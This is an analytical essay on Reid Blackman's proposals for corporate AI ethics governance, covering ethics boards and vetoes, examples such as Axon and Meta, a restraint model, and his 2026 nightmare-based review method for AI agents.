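Gorcenski (2023), a technology consultant who had earlier worked in medical device research, reviewed *Ethical Machines* in *Book Report*. She found its framework constructive and shared Blackman's contempt for vague ethics statements. But she thought he avoided the hardest subject, which was that ethical rules must sometimes "close the valves on the flow of capital". To her, he didn't seem willing to say that a company might have to give up millions or billions of dollars. She noted that he, like her, was a consultant with high-paying clients.

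In arguing for a final veto, Blackman accepts that a committee will sometimes cost its company money, but it's less clear that the company would let the veto stand if the sum were large enough. Schuett and colleagues note that senior management or the directors can disband an internal board at any time, and that its members have little protection if they argue for unwelcome measures.

Segalla and Rouziès describe a large French bank that tested whether staff emails could predict harassment and found that they could. Several senior managers still shelved the project, because employees had written the emails for work and would not have expected this use of them. The bank gave up something that worked, but not a product with billions in sales. Segalla and Rouziès also cite press and blog reports that Microsoft fired the whole ethics team for its Bing AI project when Google was close to launching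 a rival product. Such reports are weak evidence, but this case is closer to the situation Gorcenski had in mind.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to explain this kind of pressure. The paper is about AI research that ends up in weapons or surveillance, but its reasoning could apply to other profitable products. Each organisation picks a level of restraint, r, between 0 and 1. With the paper's default values, its payoff is 0.8(1 − r)R + 0.3r − 0.6r², where R is its rivals' average restraint. The first term is the advantage of not holding back fully while rivals hold back, the second is the prestige of behaving well, and the third is what the organisation loses through its own restraint.

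In the model, if rivals show no restraint, the organisation does best with a restraint level (r) of 0.25. If they choose 0.3, its best choice drops to 0.05, because it can gain more by taking the business they turned down. Everyone settles at 0.15. The model also spreads responsibility along a chain of six organisations, which leaves only about 13% of it enforceable. Multiplying 0.15 by 13% gives the share of harm that ethics reviews prevent, about 2% even if everybody completes the paperwork in full.

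A veto changes the model's result. It makes all of the responsibility enforceable and fixes restraint at the level the rule sets, so a rule set at 0.8 prevents 80% of the harm. But both effects are assumptions, so the model gives a reason to expect voluntary restraint to fail but no evidence that a veto would succeed. The modelled veto also holds every competitor to the same level, whereas a company's committee can restrain only its own company.

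Sahoo and colleagues recommend a veto with more protection than Blackman's. Universities, research funders and professional bodies would write it into contracts, grants and rules. It would cover the transfer and deployment of research but not inquiry or publication, and could be used only after a predefined trigger, such as credible military use. Members would be protected from retaliation, and people from the communities at risk would have as much power as the technical experts.

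Schuett and colleagues describe a compromise that might suit a company better, in which the directors could overrule the ethics board only by the same voting majority that the ethics board had reached. This would keep the decision away from an executive whose bonus depends on the launch, and the directors would have to take responsibility for it. They would also have less reason to abolish the ethics board the first time one of its decisions was expensive.

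### Axon and other company boards

Axon, the company that makes the Taser, had an outside ethics board for AI and policing technology for three years. Schuett and colleagues describe how it worked. The board had eleven members, and Axon's directors appointed the first ones. It met officially twice a year, with other contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and covered travel expenses. The Policing Project, an outside organisation, did research for the board and drafted its reports. The board published two of them.

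By these measures the board compared favorably with Google's short-lived, unpaid council. In 2022, Axon announced plans to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, it did not consult the board first. Nine of the eleven members resigned publicly, and the board effectively ended that June.

A veto would not have helped if Axon could still announce a product before the board had seen it. The board also needed a rule requiring Axon to submit certain products for review before announcing them, so Blackman's insistence on early review matters as much as the veto he proposes. Members could still put pressure on Axon by resigning publicly, which would embarrass the company, but they could do this only once, and it left Axon free to design the board's replacement. Late in 2022 the company announced an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with eleven members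 in the United States and seven in the United Kingdom, to give feedback on a limited number of products.

Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protection. Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust, and the board had an annual budget of $20 million. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice, and decide cases by a majority of those present. Schuett and colleagues identified it as the only ethics board whose decisions were binding in practice. But its power covers what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and reversing a decision about a post costs Meta far less than cancelling a product.

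Boards inside companies are usually less visible. Microsoft's committee, AETHER, had 20 members, advised the company's leaders and regularly invited engineers to its working groups. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an internal review committee that played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This suggests the committee had influence, though it is easier to shape how a system is released than to stop its release.

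Segalla and Rouziès wrote in 2023, without giving a count, that company IRBs were still rare. Even in Europe, they said, most companies left data protection to a compliance manager who seldom had much training in ethics. Schuett and colleagues compared boards' sizes, pay and voting rules, but not how many projects each board had stopped or whether fewer people came to harm. In 2026 Sahoo and colleagues were still calling for researchers to document real veto decisions.

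## Blackman's revision for generative AI and agents, 2023 to 2026

Blackman hasn't published a count of vetoes either, but advising large companies has changed his mind about how they should review AI. In 2022 he wanted a committee to decide the hard cases. In 2026 he told the podcast People Managing People that the standard approach to AI governance, which he defended in his first book, is "just broken" for AI agents. He still says companies need the committee, but he now wants it to vet work that other teams have already done instead of acting as a gatekeeper.

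### The committee's role from 2023 to 2025

Blackman revised his proposal gradually. In his 2023 interview with Pondering AI, he described a programme that a company introduces in phases. The first phase deals with "nightmares", his word for specific, severe outcomes that the company must avoid, and the next with things that are merely pretty bad. Early on, staff also learn to spot moral grey areas and refer them to an ethics board or risk committee, which should arguably include an ethicist. In later phases, the company trains other teams to handle some of these cases themselves.

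Blackman's Harvard Business Review article on nightmares, from the same year, also started with the company's senior leaders. Chuck Gallagher's *The Ethical Maze of Modern Technology* (2024) lists the article's steps as education, agreement among senior leaders, an analysis of gaps and feasibility, and a strategic plan.

Around early 2024, before he turned to agents, Blackman still recommended a policy and a board on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, but he was less firm about the board's veto. He said a company that really wants to put ethics first should make the board's decision final, but he also thought it could be quite reasonable to let the chief executive overrule the board when the return was large enough. On whether a company's structure should make that impossible, he said, "Probably not in many cases."

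In 2025 he wrote about agents in Harvard Business Review. According to IDM's *Companies Unprepared for Surge in Autonomous AI Systems*, he described five stages of complexity, from basic predictive tools to networks of agents that deal with other companies' agents. He had yet to find an organisation with the staff and resources to handle even the second stage. At the later stages, he warned, people can't check an agent's work in real time because there is too much data. The article included an early version of the method in his 2026 book, *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*.

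### Slow policies and poorly fitting procedures

Blackman defines an AI agent as a language model that has access to tools, such as databases, other software or other AI systems, and chooses how to reach a goal the user sets. For example, if a sales manager asks an agent to email the company's five top customers, the agent works out which database to search and which programs to use.

His first complaint is that the standard approach takes too long. He told People Managing People that the fastest company-wide policy he had seen took nine months, and that most large organisations need at least a year and some need two. His team can draft a policy in a couple of days, according to Pedowitz Group's *Why Is AI Governance Broken and What Replaces It*, a summary of another 2026 interview. Approval takes longer because working groups, senior executives, lawyers and the board of directors all have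 their say.

The company then has to translate the policy for each department, which can take years. One of Blackman's clients, a Fortune 500 consumer goods company, rewrote its policy for generative AI. He thought it was probably the most robust policy any of his clients had passed. The company was still putting it into practice when agents arrived and made it out of date.

Office politics added to the delay. At one bank, the head of AI innovation was building a programme when the department that managed model risk found out and said this was its job. At other companies, department heads refused to carry out a policy that had already passed. Blackman first blamed the technology executives in charge, who had never learned how to change an organisation, and considered training them to do it. He later decided the task itself was too big.

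His second complaint is that fixed procedures fit agents badly. In his illustrative example, a policy produces a list of 20 procedures, but for a particular agent perhaps ten are useful, ten are irrelevant, and another ten that the team needs are missing. A team that followed this policy perfectly would waste half its effort and still miss half of what it should have done. The blurb on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge* compares this to updating a guidebook about cats to cover a tiger.

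Both complaints are reasonable objections to policies and procedures, but they don't count against a committee that judges one project at a time. The wide differences between agents strengthen Blackman's original argument for reviewing projects individually. A committee doesn't need a new policy to see the danger in giving an agent both customers' financial records and an email account. Blackman therefore needs a separate reason not to send every agent to the board.

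### The board as a bottleneck

Blackman's reason is the number of cases. He describes a single board of senior executives who serve part-time while the number of proposals keeps growing. Staff add to that number because they would rather escalate a decision than take the blame for it. According to Pedowitz Group, he argued that a central board "drowns" as agents multiply, because almost every use of an agent is high risk.

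A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. A board meets monthly and can review eight projects per meeting. It receives six proposals in January, and the number rises by one every month, reaching 17 in December. In a second version, nervous staff also send the board three projects a month that they could have decided on themselves.

| End of month | Projects waiting | Projects waiting if staff escalate three more a month |
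|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 6 |
| June | 6 | 21 |
| September | 21 | 45 |
| December | 45 | 78 |

If staff escalate only the cases they must, the board has no backlog in March, but by the end of December the next project will wait five to six months. If staff also escalate cases they don't have to, that wait will be almost ten months, longer than Blackman's fastest client took to pass an entire policy.

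Now suppose teams do the analysis and the board only checks it, which takes the board a third of the time. The board can then handle 24 projects a month, so even with the extra cases it has no backlog that year. But if proposals keep growing at the same rate, a queue forms again the following May. In this example, vetting gives the board 16 months without a backlog, and it works only if the board can trust the teams' analysis.

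Letting one member approve low-risk projects, as medical boards do, won't shorten the queue much if nearly every agent is high risk. But a company could also appoint a second board or hire full-time reviewers, so the queue alone is a weak reason to move the work to project teams. Blackman's better reason is that the teams know more about what can go wrong. According to Pedowitz Group, he thinks people in personnel, marketing or a clinic understand how things go wrong there in ways that data scientists don't. A board of senior executives probably lacks that understanding too.

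### Three questions and a worksheet

Blackman's new method starts with three questions. What are the ethical nightmares? What resources do we have, or need, to avoid them? How should we train people to use those resources? A company can ask these questions about one AI system, a department or the whole organisation. He wants every employee to learn them, along with the basic risks of AI.

Blackman begins with nightmares because people agree on them more easily than on values. When he asked executives what fairness meant, they gave contradictory answers or stared at him, and the procedures he drew from such values bored them. But a personnel manager can easily name a nightmare, such as discovering that the company's software had systematically denied interviews to women over 40. Engineers already work this way when they look for ways a plane could break, and Blackman admits that the approach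 seems obvious in hindsight.

A nightmare has to be specific enough to act on, and "data gets leaked" is too vague. Pedowitz Group reports the example of an agent that sends internal documents and has access to customers' financial information and an email server. The nightmare is that it sends a client's file to Brian Johnson instead of Barry Johnson. A team can act on that, perhaps by making the agent ask for confirmation when two names are similar.

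For projects that need more attention, the company forms an Ethical Nightmare Challenge (ENC) team. A team buying hiring software might include people from personnel, data science, legal, risk and compliance. Blackman says someone from the vendor would ideally join too, because the vendor will be responsible for some of the safeguards. That could also help the buyer find out how the model works.

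The team fills in a worksheet as it follows a seven-step method. Blackman's training site, The Ethical Nightmare Challenge, offers a course for team leaders on how to identify, score and avoid nightmares. In his interviews he explains the main parts of the method. The team lists the nightmares, scores how likely each one is and how bad it would be, and combines the two into an overall score to decide which to tackle first. It chooses safeguards and training, then decides whether it has reduced the risk enough to deploy the system. It must also decide how to monitor the system afterwards.

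Departments can have their own ENC teams, which support project teams by keeping an inventory of known nightmares and a library of ways to avoid them, or by holding regular meetings where project leaders share their experiences. This looks like a more modest version of the "ethical case law" Blackman wanted the committee to build. A library of safeguards is useful, but it won't ensure that two teams reach the same decision about similar projects.

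### A marketing agent that invents product features

One of Blackman's examples is a marketing agent that invents product features. The company, product and scores here are fictional, to show how a team might work through such a case.

A company that sells baby monitors wants an agent to write a personal email to each customer, using the product database and the customer's past purchases. The ENC team starts with "the agent makes things up" but soon sees that this is too vague. Getting a monitor's colour wrong would be embarrassing, but the nightmare is that the agent tells parents the monitor will detect if their baby stops breathing, which it can't, and they rely on it.

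The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two numbers. The wrong colour gets 4 for likelihood and 1 for impact, so its score is 4. The false safety claim gets 3 and 5, so its score is 15 and the team deals with it first. The team has agreed not to launch with any score above 6.

The data scientist suggests making the agent look up each feature in the product database before it writes. According to Pedowitz Group, Blackman thinks this kind of retrieval can reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them. The team lowers the likelihood to 2, which still leaves a score of 10. The marketing manager, who knows which claims parents care about most, proposes that a person approve every email that mentions safety. Blackman's point is that the two can reduce the risk enough only by working together.

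The approvers then need training to recognize that a confident, well-written sentence may be false, and to check it against the product's specifications. Someone must also calculate how long the checking will take. If the agent writes 2,000 emails a day that mention safety, and each takes a minute to check, the company needs more than 33 hours of checking every day. Blackman warned about this problem with human review in 2025. A better safeguard might be to stop the agent from writing about safety and have the software insert a paragraph that the lawyers have approved.

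With that change, the team lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 5, so the agent can launch. The discussion has improved the product. But the launch depends on whether the team rates the likelihood as 1 or 2, and nobody on the team has data to settle it. The marketing manager, who helps choose the rating, wants the agent running before Christmas.

### Who can still stop a project

Blackman's final veto would have kept launch decisions away from people with a stake in them, but under his new method the person who wants the launch may sit on the team that scores its risks. He calls ENC teams the "first layer" of accountability and says that much of the blame for a reckless launch belongs to whoever approved it. He didn't tell People Managing People who should give that approval, or what happens if the risk specialist objects to a launch the business owner wants.

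He also doubts that one person can always be held responsible for an agent. He compares an agent's failure to a helicopter crash, where the fault may lie with the design, the manufacturing, the maintenance or the pilot. An agent can fail because of the underlying model, another company's tool or a change by the firm's own developers. He says nobody should be blamed for a failure they could not reasonably have foreseen. That seems fair, but it makes a written record of who raised which concern even more important.

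Blackman's experience gives some reason to doubt that teams can judge their own work. He said on The Road to Accountable AI that companies often say they check for bias, but that when his firm looks more closely, it finds they do very little. He put this down to self-deception or ignorance. A project team could fool itself in the same way, and a board that reads only the finished worksheet might not notice.

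INFORMS's *Cyber Resilience in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (2026) takes a firmer line, arguing that executives cannot delegate ownership of an agent's risk appetite (how much risk the company will accept) "to the teams building the agents". It says senior leaders must define which kinds of decisions an agent may make unsupervised and which always need a human.

Blackman leaves risk appetite to the client, which doesn't settle who inside the company sets it. The two positions are compatible if executives set a few limits and teams work within them. But senior leaders would have to agree on company-wide limits, and Blackman wants to avoid waiting for that agreement. They should approve a page of limits faster than a full policy, though his account of office politics suggests even that might not be quick.

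The teams Blackman described to the two interviewers include neither an ethicist nor an independent outsider. The vendor's representative comes from outside the company but has a product to sell. The ethicist and the independent outsider could keep their seats on the board, but there they would see only the cases that reach it. Leaving the ethicist off a project team does little harm when everyone can recognise the nightmare, as with the baby monitor. It matters more when every option is a nightmare for somebody, as when the bank had to choose between unfair lending and an unlawful correction. It may also matter when nobody on the team has thought of the harm, as could easily have happened with the hospital risk score.

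Some projects will never reach the board, or even an ENC team. Blackman would form teams only where a company needs them, such as for a high-risk system but not a minor one, so someone has to decide which projects need a team before the careful scoring begins. He also says that employees can now build their own agents and that companies can't predict what they will make. The only safeguard for these agents may be an employee who remembers the three questions. If almost every agent is high risk, as he believes, the company will need many teams or will have to leave much risky work without one.

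Blackman's best answer is that companies can try the method cheaply, in a ten-week pilot with two or three project teams, and then expand it or stop. A company could not test a company-wide policy that way. But Blackman, who also sells training in the method, reported no results from pilots in either 2026 interview, and independent reviews of the book are hard to find.

Ten weeks is long enough to find out whether teams like the worksheet, and perhaps whether they change their designs because of it, but too short to show that they have prevented a rare disaster. In 2024 Blackman said he counted his work a success if clients more or less followed his advice and put their programmes into practice, which measures adoption, not harm avoided. A pilot could at least record how many projects each team changed or stopped, and have someone outside the team score the same nightmares without seeing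 its answers. It could also test whether companies that take these risks seriously can move faster, a claim Blackman used to dismiss as "BS" but now accepts for agents.
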